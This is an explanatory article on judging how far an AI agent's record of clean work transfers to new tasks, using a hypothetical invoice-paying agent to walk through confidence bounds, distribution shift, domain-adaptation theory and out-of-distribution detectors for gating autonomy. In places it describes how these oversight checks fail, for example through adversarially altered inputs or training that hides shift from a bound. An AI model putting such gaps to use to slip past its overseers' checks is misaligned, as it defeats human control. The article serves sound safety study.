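# Estimating task similarity to decide how far an AI agent's reliability record transfers

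## What does an agent's reliability record cover, and what counts as a similar task?

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as opening files, sending messages or paying bills. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent runs without its user's involvement, and treats it as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. Whoever runs an agent therefore has to decide when to stop checking its work, and usually does so because the work has been good so far. That is reasonable while the work stays the same, but when the next task is different, someone must judge whether it is similar enough to the earlier ones for their results to carry over. Researchers have several methods for estimating this, most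 of which come from older problems in statistics and machine learning.

A hypothetical company's accounts-payable agent has processed 300 supplier invoices without an error, matching each one to a purchase order and paying it. The company now wants it to refund a supplier whose bank details have changed since the last payment. Should the agent issue the refund without human approval?

The logged outcomes of the 300 invoices make up the agent's *reliability record*. A *gate* is a rule for deciding whether the agent may act alone on a task or on one step of it, and *escalation* means handing the task or step to a person or a stronger system. Reliability can mean more than a count of successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also measure whether an agent repeats its results from run to run, withstands small disturbances and gives warning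 when it is likely to fail. But the count is the natural place to start because it allows some exact calculations.

### What 300 clean invoices establish

If every invoice has the same unknown chance ε of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of n clean invoices in a row is (1 − ε)^n. A long clean run is unlikely if ε is large, so the 95% upper limit on ε is the value at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening, given by (1 − ε)^n = 0.05. This is the largest failure rate that the clean run doesn't rule out. Taking logarithms, with ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε for small ε, gives ε ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons who read or write reports of zero complications. For n = 300, it gives a limit of 1%, and the exact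 equation gives 0.99%. A single error among the 300 would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Taneja and Weber, who build a gate for agents' commands at the start-up Pheo, examine the common rule of thumb that ten clean approvals are enough. Ten clean trials cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is easily mistaken for the chance that the eleventh action fails, which is 1 in 12 if every failure rate is treated as equally likely at the start. After 300 clean invoices, the same calculation gives a 1 in 302 chance that the next one fails. But a low failure rate per invoice can still make an error likely over a year's work. If the true rate were 1%, the next 300 invoices would have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

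Three hundred invoices from a dozen suppliers, each with its own template, amount to fewer than 300 independent trials. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI procedure for deciding whether an agent qualifies for a given business workflow, counts repeated runs of one case as a single case. Where cases cluster by customer or account, it computes the confidence limit at that level. Taneja and Weber think selection is a more serious problem. If a clerk checked each payment and stopped the bad ones, the clean record reflects the work of both the agent and the clerk, and letting the agent act alone removes the clerk's checks. They know of no way to correct for this from the log itself. For the invoice agent, whether anyone was checking probably matters more than whether the record covers 300 or 400 invoices.

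The 1% is also an average. If one type of invoice makes up one in 200 of the total, the agent could get it wrong every time and still have an overall error rate of only 0.5%, and a run of 300 invoices would include none of that type about 22% of the time. The record may be even less informative about the refund, since the agent's routine work may contain no refunds at all. The formula takes no account of what the tasks were, and would give the same 1% if the agent had sorted 300 photographs without error. Applying the figure to the refund requires assuming that the refund is in effect one more draw from the pool that produced the invoices, and no number of error-free invoices can establish that.

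### How tasks move away from the record

Statisticians call the pattern of how often each sort of task occurs in the pool a *distribution*, and they treat the record as a sample from it. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the tasks in the record and the tasks the agent is now given.

The milder kind is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of tasks changes but the chance of success on any given task stays the same. For example, an agent might fail on 0.5% of invoices that arrive as clean PDFs and 10% of those that arrive as phone photographs. If photographs make up 5% of the invoices, it fails on about 1% overall. If they rise to half, it fails on just over 5%, though it is no worse at handling either format. Someone who knows the new mix can correct for this by reweighting the old results, provided the record includes enough photographs. The part of the task space where the record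 has enough cases is its *support*, and a task unlike those in the record is *out-of-distribution*. Reweighting can't help with the refund, because the record contains no refunds.

The harder case is a task that looks the same but has a different chance of success. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, created such cases for agents that work through the command line. They took tasks that an agent had solved and used a language model to identify unstated assumptions that the solution relied on, such as a folder the agent could write to or a particular version of a tool. They then broke one of those assumptions without changing the instruction or the test of success. On their largest set, of 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average over seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Success on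 the original tasks was a poor guide to the size of the fall. GPT-5.4-mini started at 94.5% and lost 32.6 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 89.4% and lost 15.1.

Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the original solution, so their figures don't estimate how often such changes happen in an ordinary office. But the instruction is identical within each pair, so any similarity measure based on the instruction alone would rate the pair a perfect match. The invoice agent would face an equivalent change if its accounting package began storing amounts with tax included.

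### Similar in what respect?

Shifts aside, someone who wants to know the chance that the agent gets this refund right would naturally look up how it did on similar tasks. The agent got all 300 of its past payments right, but it has no record on refunds or on payments to accounts it has never paid before.

This is the *reference-class problem*. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition in which the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes with different rates, and neither class contains the other. The paper quotes a version of an old legal puzzle in which a thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten have paid. Ten of the crowd are boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed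 with the crowd, the scouts or the Canadians. Narrowing the class helps only up to a point, because a class whose members match Alfred in every way contains only Alfred. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), by the philosopher Alan Hájek, argues that versions of the problem affect not only the frequency account of probability but also the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts, so an operator who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still faces it.

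Roth and Tolbert partly resolve the problem of conflicting models when there are many predictions. If two models disagree substantially over a sizeable share of cases, the outcomes of those cases, taken together, will show that at least one model is wrong. A company with thousands of refunds could settle disagreements this way, but it couldn't settle one from a single refund. Testable claims about a gate therefore concern its results over many tasks, not its decision on a particular one.

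Goodman (1972) argues more bluntly in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until one specifies in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may group bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and ownership. Goodman's better-known "grue" puzzle raises a related problem for predictions from experience. Call a thing grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but "green" predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while "grue" predicts that they will be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from experience therefore requires some way to tell properties that project to new cases from properties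 that don't. The invoice record presents the same problem, because all 300 payments fit both "pays correctly" and "pays correctly as long as the bank details on file are genuine".

Two tasks can match in at least six respects, and they differ in what they have to do with reliability.

| Respect | Routine invoice against refund | Bearing on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Same: money owed to suppliers | Weak on its own |
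| Format | Nearly the same documents and forms | Weak, unless the agent misreads certain layouts |
| Tools | Same payment system and supplier file | Moderate: shared tools bring shared faults |
| Difficulty | Matching figures, against judging whether a request is genuine | Strong |
| Likely cause of failure | A misread amount, against a forged change of bank details | Strongest |
| Cost of error | An overpayment the supplier returns, against money a thief keeps | None, though it bears on whether to take the risk |

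The refund most resembles the invoices in topic, format and tools, which are also the similarities a quick look would pick up. The right-hand column is based on reasoning, not measurement, and the answer can change a good deal depending on which kind of similarity is used. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to place tasks from 43 agent benchmarks in two classifications of human work. The tasks covered 56.5% of the categories when sorted by occupation and 85.4% when sorted by skill, because a task from one narrow job can draw on several general skills. So the claim that an agent has done this sort of task before might be true under one classification and false under the other, regardless of how well the agent did it.

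Guessing which differences are harmless is risky too. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, then repeated the tasks with tool failures, with reformatted data and with reworded instructions. Most models did about as well as before when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions hurt many of the models, some much more than others, even though it leaves a task identical in every respect listed in the table.

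### Whose record is it?

The agent has to stay similar as well. A record comes from one model, running inside one piece of software with one set of permissions. Chatrath and colleagues tie each qualification to those things and to the population of tasks. If the company changes only the reliability it requires or the price of a human check, it can recalculate from the old results, but it has to run the cases again if the model, tools or tasks change materially. Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) and warn that a different one could give a quite different profile. They also want tests repeated over time as conditions change.

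Discarding the whole record after every small update seems excessive, since the new version will often share most of the old one's strengths and faults. The record is weaker evidence after an update, but neither work gives a rate for discounting it. A change of permissions can matter even when the model stays the same. An agent that has prepared 300 payments for a manager's approval has no record of releasing payments. If the manager moves from being an approver to an observer, in Feng and colleagues' terms, the resulting system has no track record.

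### The simplest gate, and how to test one

The simplest gate multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the harm a failure would do, and lets the agent act alone if the product falls below a threshold. A sensible threshold is the cost of a human check. Suppose a clerk's check costs $5 and a mistaken invoice payment costs $200 to put right. If the upper limit on the probability of failure is 1%, the expected loss is at most $2, so the agent may proceed. For a $40,000 refund that a thief would keep, the probability of failure has to be below 1 in 8,000. Showing that by the 3/n rule would take 24,000 refunds without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take roughly three billion failure-free runs.

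Some researchers question multiplying a failure's probability by its severity when the harm is severe. Taneja and Weber propose requiring more evidence when the tolerance for failure is lower, with 59 clean runs for a 5% failure rate and 149 for 2%. But in their gate, 13 of 33 classes of action never become automatic, because they argue that no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable. Rabanser and colleagues do score safety as probability times severity, but they leave that score out of their overall average, where the successes would obscure a rare disaster. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation they found in the customer-service tasks.

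The probability of failure is hard to estimate, and measures of similarity are attempts to estimate it or at least to rank tasks by it. Suppose a score is meant to be high when the agent is likely to succeed, and the agent acts alone whenever the score reaches a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of tasks that the agent then handles alone. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if the score predicts success well, it also lowers the error rate among the tasks the agent still handles alone. Plotting that error rate against coverage for every threshold shows how much the error rate changes as coverage falls.

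The curve needs a baseline because escalating tasks always removes some errors. If an agent would fail on 50 of 1,000 tasks and the gate escalates 200, choosing those 200 at random would catch ten failures on average and leave an error rate of 5% among the rest, the same as without escalation. A gate that catches 30 failures leaves 20 in 800, or 2.5%. Only the difference between 5% and 2.5% is due to how the gate chooses tasks.

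*AUROC* summarizes the quality of a score in one number, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen task on which the agent succeeded has a higher score than a randomly chosen task on which it failed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a score meant to flag failures, it is the chance that the failed task has the higher score. AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but it isn't enough to approve a gate because it ignores how serious errors are and how many tasks a company has the capacity to escalate.

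Chatrath and colleagues show how much a score can matter. They ran 16 agents on 750 audits of hospital records and used each agent's stated confidence as the score for deciding which cases to escalate to human reviewers, assuming that the reviewers would get 90% of those cases right. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Those figures come from thresholds set to reach 81% on a separate half of the cases, which left a margin. Reaching 81% by escalating cases at random would require review of roughly 48% of cases for either agent. By this rough estimate, using confidence avoided eight or nine reviews per 100 cases for GPT-5.4 and about 19 for Sonnet 5.

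The invoice agent's record cannot be used for this test because it contains no failures. There are no success-failure pairs from which to compute an AUROC and no errors to plot, and every gate, including the lottery, would get a perfect result. Testing a gate requires tasks on which the agent sometimes fails, and the outcomes of the tasks the gate would have escalated. Chatrath and colleagues got both by letting every agent finish every case and applying the thresholds afterwards. This was harmless because they used old hospital records, but doing the same with live refunds would be expensive.

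## What can theory guarantee about tasks outside the record?

The invoice company knows how all 300 recorded payments turned out, and it may also have some unprocessed refund requests. Can it use both to calculate an upper limit on the agent's failure rate for refunds? Learning theorists call this problem *domain adaptation*. They usually study classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a few categories, so for now suppose that the agent only marks each request "pay" or "hold", and that the company knows the right answers only for the recorded tasks.

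### The standard bound

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is:

error on new tasks ≤ error on recorded tasks + half the divergence + λ

The first term on the right comes straight from the record. The *divergence* measures how far the two sets of tasks differ. To define it, Ben-David and colleagues first fix a class of rules, such as all rules that add up weighted word counts and compare the total with a cut-off. For each pair of rules in the class, they take the group of tasks on which the two rules disagree and compare that group's share of each set. The divergence is twice the largest difference in share. They don't search every possible group of tasks because nobody can estimate the resulting divergence reliably from a finite sample, and it picks up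 differences that don't matter to any classifier of interest. The last term, λ, is the error rate on the recorded tasks plus the error rate on the new ones, for the single rule in the class that makes this sum smallest.

The proof compares the agent with the best joint rule. If the agent gets a new task wrong, then either the rule also gets it wrong or the two disagree, so the agent's error on new tasks is at most the rule's error there plus the rate at which they disagree. By the definition of the divergence, that rate can exceed their rate of disagreement on recorded tasks by at most half the divergence. On recorded tasks, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their recorded errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the joint rule's error rates on new and recorded tasks.

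An operator can estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers for the new tasks. The operator mixes equal numbers of recorded and new tasks and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is right on a share *a* of them, half the divergence is about 2*a* − 1. That value is zero if the classifier is guessing and one if it never makes a mistake.

Suppose an agent made errors on 4% of its recorded tasks, and the classifier can tell recorded from new tasks 80% of the time. Half the divergence is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the bound is 4% + 60% + λ = 64% + λ. The correct bound may be higher, because the trained classifier might not be the best in its class, and even the best one gives only a lower limit on the divergence in the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues use this estimate because computing a proper upper limit is intractable for their linear rules.

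### Why the bound permits almost nothing

In the earlier example of a $5 check and a $200 mistake, the agent could act alone if its chance of failure was below 2.5%. With a recorded error of 1% and a λ of zero, the bound would meet that standard only if the classifier was right no more than 50.75% of the time. But a program that searched for the word "refund" would probably tell invoices and refunds apart almost perfectly, which would push the bound to about 100%.

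The bound is this high because it covers the worst case. It treats a new letterhead and a forged bank account alike, as long as rules in the class can respond to either. In the 80% example, the agent might do just as well on the new tasks as on the old ones. The bound is also high because the theorem covers every rule in the class at once, including the agent's own. A class rich enough to include the behaviour of a large neural network will usually also contain rules that separate the old tasks from the new ones.

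With 300 tasks in each set and a class of the lowest useful complexity, the sampling allowance in the published formula adds about 94 percentage points at 95% confidence. Ben-David and colleagues had far more data and still considered it much too little for a meaningful number. They trained classifiers to tell praise from complaint in Amazon reviews of five types of product, with 1,600 labelled and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews for each type. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing reviews was by itself well above one half. But classifiers trained on more distant types made more errors on clothing reviews, so the distances ranked the types usefully. An operator could therefore use the divergence to decide which new work to examine first, but not to justify letting the agent act alone.

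λ is a more basic difficulty. Suppose the best joint rule is "pay if the amount matches our files". It is nearly perfect on invoices, but its error on refunds depends on how many of the matching requests are forged, and the company can learn that only by investigating refunds. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled new data to estimate λ would have little need for the old data. They treat it as negligible for reviews, where one rule that counts positive and negative words should work for both kettles and novels. That seems reasonable for reviews. It is much less so for the refund, where whether a payment is correct depends on something the invoices never tested.

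Later theorists have mostly kept a term of this kind. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks 16 of the 24 entries in its summary table of published bounds as having a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. The survey also limits domain adaptation to cases where the inputs change and the task stays the same. Moving from invoices to refunds arguably changes both.

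### Other ways to measure the difference

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) generalized the divergence so that mistakes can differ in size. For any two rules, scoring one rule's answers against the other's gives an average penalty on the recorded tasks and another on the new tasks. The *discrepancy distance* is the largest gap between these two averages over all pairs of rules in the class. If every mistake counts as one error, it equals half of Ben-David and colleagues' divergence. The penalty could also be the difference in dollars between two payments, which would suit an agent that sometimes pays slightly wrong amounts.

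The newer bound can also be tighter. In the extreme case where the class contains only one rule, which is wrong on 4% of both sets, the older bound is 12% plus the discrepancy and the newer one is 4% plus the discrepancy. Neither bound is always lower, and the saving matters little if the discrepancy is 60 points. The newer bound also includes the error of the best rule for the new tasks, and measuring that error again requires right answers. It holds only for symmetric penalties, meaning that paying a forged request has to count the same as holding a genuine one. For a $40,000 refund, the first mistake could lose the whole sum, while the second might require only a phone call to fix.

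Mansour and colleagues also look for the reweighting of the recorded tasks that minimizes the discrepancy. They show that if some region of the task space contains new tasks and no recorded ones, the discrepancy can't fall below that region's share of the new tasks. If refunds make up 10% of the agent's new work, and rules in the class can single them out, the discrepancy is at least 10% however the company weights its invoices.

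Many models nevertheless do well on data that these distances suggest they can't handle. Starting from that observation, *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) replaces closeness with the assumption that tasks can be described in a way that places every new task near recorded tasks with the same right answer. The problem is then to find that description. Suppose the candidates for the payment agent are whether the amount matches and whether the request came from the supplier's usual email address. If some recorded requests came from the usual address but were wrong, the record alone rules out the address as a sufficient description. If both descriptions fit the record perfectly, the unprocessed refunds can still help, because under one of them the refunds may look unlike anything recorded. But if the refunds look familiar under both, and the two descriptions imply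 different answers, only actual refund outcomes can decide between them. This is Goodman's problem of "green" and "grue" again, though theorists can now say which kind of data would resolve it. Operators usually have neither the very large samples nor the purpose-built classifier that the paper's guarantees assume.

### Two worlds that look the same

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can, in general, estimate the failure rate directly from the record and the unprocessed requests.

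An agent with a record on invoices might receive 100 refund requests, each asking for payment to a new account, and pay them all. Its error rate is 0% if the suppliers wrote all the requests and 100% if thieves wrote them all in exactly the same words. The invoice record and the text of the requests are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these must give the same estimated error rate in both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in at least one case. Ten thousand more invoices or unprocessed requests would not change this.

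The general theorem has the same structure. One can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new tasks only if the record, the unlabelled tasks and one's assumptions together leave a single possible pattern of right answers. If two patterns remain, a classifier could give the answer less likely under the first pattern wherever the two differ. Its error rate would then be higher under the first pattern than under the second, and the data would not show which pattern is true. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best classifier.

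The operator can still estimate reliability under some assumptions about how the tasks have shifted. Assuming covariate shift is enough if the record contains every sort of task that now turns up, since the operator can reweight the old results. Assuming *label shift* is also enough. Under label shift, the proportion of tasks with each right answer changes, but tasks with a given right answer look the same as before. The operator has to know which of the two has happened, as Garg and colleagues demonstrate with a pair of overlapping bell curves. Suppose, for example, that an agent holds payment requests with an urgent tone and pays the rest. Its record covers 1,000 requests, of which 100 were forged, and 80 of the forged requests and 90 of the genuine ones were urgent. The share of urgent requests now rises from 17% to 45%. This could be label shift, with more forgers writing as they always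 did. It could also be covariate shift, with everyone writing more urgently and an urgent request no more likely to be forged than before.

| Share of all requests | Record | New tasks, if forgers have multiplied | New tasks, if urgency has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 17% | 45% | 45% |
| Genuine but held | 9% | 5% | 23.8% |
| Forged but paid | 2% | 10% | 1.3% |
| All errors | 11% | 15% | 25.1% |

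The last two columns both fit the same record and unlabelled requests. The total error rate is lower if forgers have multiplied, but the agent then pays almost eight times as many forged requests. An operator who picked the wrong assumption could therefore misjudge both the error rate and the danger.

Garg and colleagues still propose a practical estimator, and it often works. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of recorded cases below it equals the classifier's recorded error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate for those cases. On new photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, the best version was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It did worse when the new photographs showed subtypes that were missing from training, such as unfamiliar breeds within a known category of animal. On one set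 of animal pictures, it was off by an average of 11.4 points for new subtypes and 4.2 for familiar ones. On a set of object pictures, the averages were 18.3 and 10.3 points.

A refund is more like a new subtype than a new photograph of a familiar subtype. The clean invoice record is also a problem for this estimator. Because the agent made no recorded errors, the cut-off falls below its lowest recorded confidence, so the estimator counts every refund where the agent is at least that confident as a success.

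### When the answer can be a list

A classifier could also return several plausible answers when it is unsure. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the impossibility result to these *prediction sets*. The sets must contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, within each category. This requirement would stop a rule from doing well on average by handling the many genuine requests correctly while missing most of the forged ones.

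Returning every category would always meet the target, but it would be as useless as a gate that escalates every task. Han and colleagues therefore study how much larger the returned sets must be when a rule has to meet the target without seeing any right answers for the new tasks. They again construct two worlds with identical observable data. In the payment example, forgeries occur only among odd-looking requests in the first world, but also among ordinary-looking ones in the second. To include "forged" often enough in the second world, the rule has to add it to many ordinary-looking requests. Those additions are unnecessary in the first world, but nothing in the data distinguishes the two. Even a randomized rule must therefore return larger sets than necessary in the first world or miss too many forgeries in the second.

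Right answers for some new tasks do help, and Han and colleagues calculate how many are needed. With two categories, a 90% target and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 42 labelled examples of each category to set any useful cut-off, and at least 437 if the target is 99%. Halving the permitted error in the cut-offs roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. Finding enough examples of a rare category requires checking many more tasks. If one refund request in 100 is forged, finding 42 forgeries would mean investigating about 4,200 requests.

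### Betting against the worst case

The two-world proof depends on a world in which the correct labels are the worst possible for the classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept the proof but consider such worlds unlikely, because classifiers in them would score exactly 0% on new data, which hardly ever happens.

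Their method looks for a plausible bad case. They freeze the classifier and train a second one, the *critic*, to agree with it on the recorded tasks and disagree on the new ones. The critic represents an alternative set of right answers that still fits the old data. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the rate at which the two disagree on new tasks minus the rate on recorded tasks. If the best critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of recorded tasks and 12% of new ones, the discrepancy is 10 points. With a recorded error of 4%, the bound on the new-task error is then 14% plus a sampling allowance. This bound can be much lower than Ben-David and colleagues' because it concerns a single classifier, whereas theirs covers every pair of rules in a class.

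The critic has to be simple, so Rosenfeld and Garg restrict it to a linear function of either the features the classifier has already computed or the scores it gives each category. They assume that the true answers do not produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. Under this assumption, if no simple critic can both fit the record and disagree with the classifier on the new tasks, the classifier's error on those tasks should be low. They note that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The proof therefore adds little security beyond the assumption, which is supported mainly by empirical evidence.

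Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image collections, covering objects, satellite photographs and medical slides, with a permitted failure rate of 1%. The results below are for classifiers that were not trained to make old and new data look alike.

| Method | How often the true error was within the predicted error | Average gap between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' confidence cut-off | 30.0% | 6.7 points |
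| Critic using category scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
| Critic using all features | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Critic using category scores, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8.3 points |

The confidence cut-off is an estimate, so it need not err on the safe side, but an operator who used it as a limit would usually have been too optimistic. The critic using category scores was almost always safe, but its gap was much larger. An average gap of 15 points would be acceptable for a task where a 20% error rate is tolerable, but far too large for the payment agent's 2.5%.

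The category-score bound held less often, in only 75% of cases, after *domain-adversarial* training, which teaches a model to represent old and new data so similarly that they can't be told apart. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such training hides the differences that a critic would need. A company that trained its agent to represent refunds and invoices alike could therefore make this bound look better without making the agent safer.

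The sampling allowance is a problem here too. At 95% confidence, it is about 19 points with 300 recorded tasks and 100 new ones, and more than 100 points for a single refund. Even if there were no recorded errors and no critic could find a discrepancy, the company would need about 12,000 recorded tasks and 12,000 new ones to reduce the allowance to 2.5 points.

### A flaw in the critic's training

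The bound is safe only if the critic finds a large enough disagreement. Standard training methods can't optimize a count of disagreements, because it jumps between whole numbers, so researchers train the critic on a smooth substitute called a *surrogate loss*. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual surrogates are inconsistent when there are more than two categories, meaning that optimizing them can fail to find the largest disagreement even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

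The failure occurs on inputs that are somewhat more common among the new tasks than in the record. The critic should disagree with the classifier on these inputs, because it gains more on the new tasks than it loses on the old ones. But under Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate, the best critic agrees with the classifier when the difference in frequency is modest. With ten categories, that means inputs between 1 and 1.8 times as common among the new tasks. This makes the measured discrepancy too small and the error bound too low.

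Marchant and colleagues propose a replacement surrogate that penalizes the critic only for the probability it gives to the classifier's answer, however it spreads the rest. They prove that this surrogate is consistent. When they repeated the image experiments, the new surrogate gave a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. Among models with domain-adversarial training, the true error exceeded the bound 13 times with the old surrogate and six times with the new one.

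The correction doesn't restore the full guarantee. With either surrogate, the bound failed more often than it should have when the permitted failure rate was small. Consistency also assumes an unrestricted critic, but the critics in these experiments were linear. The corrected surrogate gives a larger discrepancy, which raises the bound, so a gate using it would escalate more tasks. For an agent that chooses only between "pay" and "hold", the correction changes nothing, because the old and new surrogates are equivalent for two categories.

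Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the new images slightly, choosing changes that would push the bound below the true error. The more images they altered, up to half of the set, the more the bound underestimated the error, although their surrogate had the fewest failures whatever share was altered. This matters for refunds because Rosenfeld and Garg justify their assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the new data to defeat the classifier, and a thief who forges a change of bank details is trying to do something very similar.

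Critics may be more useful for warning against using a model on new cases than for approving its use. Marchant and colleagues tried their surrogate in an existing test that flags a batch of cases when a critic can disagree with the model unusually often. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity, the test had an AUROC of 0.821 with the old surrogate and 0.908 with the new one when given ten new patients. With 50 patients, both were close to perfect. Ten cases are far too few for a useful error bound, but they can be enough to detect a change.

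### From one prediction to many actions

All of these results concern a program that makes one prediction per input and whose predictions don't affect its inputs. But an agent's early actions affect what it sees later. If the refund agent opens the wrong supplier's file at step 3 of 20, the remaining 17 steps may involve screens that aren't in its record. The company can collect refund requests in advance, but to collect the screens the agent will see, it has to let the agent work, at least in a test copy of the payment system. So the company may lack even the unlabelled data that the theorems require.

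Small error rates also accumulate over the steps of a task. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 20-step task would fail about 18% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, because real steps are rarely independent and a mistake may be harmless if the agent notices it. Either way, a guarantee for the average step doesn't guarantee the whole task. The dependence between steps also means that 300 tasks of 20 steps each don't provide 6,000 independent observations.

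Treating a whole task as a single prediction avoids the problem of steps. The input is the instruction, and the two categories are "the agent succeeds" and "the agent fails". A rule that always predicts success then has an error rate equal to the agent's failure rate, and Ben-David and colleagues' bound applies to that rule however many steps the task takes. Their definitions also allow for an agent that succeeds on the same instruction only some of the time.

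The drawback of this approach is that everything the instruction leaves out ends up in λ. The two tasks in each of Singh and colleagues' pairs have identical instructions, so a classifier reading them could only guess which task was altered, and the divergence would be zero. GPT-5.5 still failed 22.5 points more often on the altered tasks, so λ must be at least 22.5% for the bound to hold. The whole increase is in λ, the one term the operator can't measure beforehand. Adding details of the environment to the input would move some of the increase into the divergence, but only if the operator knew which details mattered.

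The critic method is harder to adapt. Two agents can take different routes through a payment system and both issue the correct refund, so disagreement between their actions doesn't mean either is wrong. The method would have to compare results instead, such as who received how much money. The critic also uses features or scores from inside the classifier, which a company that rents its model from a supplier often can't see. The company could train a critic on another model's representation of the tasks, but Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments give no evidence that their assumption would hold in that case.

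Outcomes on the new tasks remove most of these difficulties and can make the old record redundant fairly quickly. Ben-David and colleagues work out how a learner should weight old and new labelled examples in training. With settings close to those of their review experiments, the best weight on the old examples falls to zero once there are about 3,130 new ones, however many old ones are available. The payment company doesn't need to train anything, so it could start with fewer. Suppose a clerk checked 300 refunds, and the company scored the agent's proposed decisions before the clerk corrected any. If the agent made no errors, the result would support the same 1% limit for refunds as the existing record does for invoices. The calculation would still require independence and a stable mix of tasks, but it wouldn't need a divergence or λ.

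## Can a detector tell that a task lies outside the record?

Checking 300 refunds takes time, and the first request arrives before anyone has checked one. Until the checks are done, the company could try something less ambitious than estimating a failure rate. If a program can recognize that a request is unlike anything in the invoice record, the gate can escalate it and let the agent handle the rest. Such a program, called an *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector*, learns only from familiar examples, scores each new task and flags the task if the score crosses a threshold.

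### Confidence and distance

Some detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to its own outputs. If the payment agent assigns "pay" a probability of 97% and "hold" 3%, its confidence score is 0.97. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the score is 0.55, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the request. For a model that reads or writes text, a common score is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). If every token in a text had a probability of one half, the text's perplexity is 2. If every token had a probability of one tenth, it is 10.

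The other family uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input, such as a text or a screenshot, so that inputs it treats as alike lie close together. The simplest detector of this family measures how far a new task lies from the average of the recorded ones. But invoices may vary a great deal in one direction, such as length, and hardly at all in another. *Mahalanobis distance* allows for this by measuring in units of the record's own spread:

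distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the recorded embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the invoice embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation. A task 5 units from the average along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, while a task 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5.

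Distance to an average works badly when the record forms separate clumps. If half the invoices are scans and half are electronic forms, a task midway between the two lies exactly at the centre and resembles neither. A detector that measures the distance to the *nearest neighbours*, the few recorded tasks closest to the new one, would flag it. (An operator could also use those neighbours' outcomes to predict success, which is a separate use of the same distances.)

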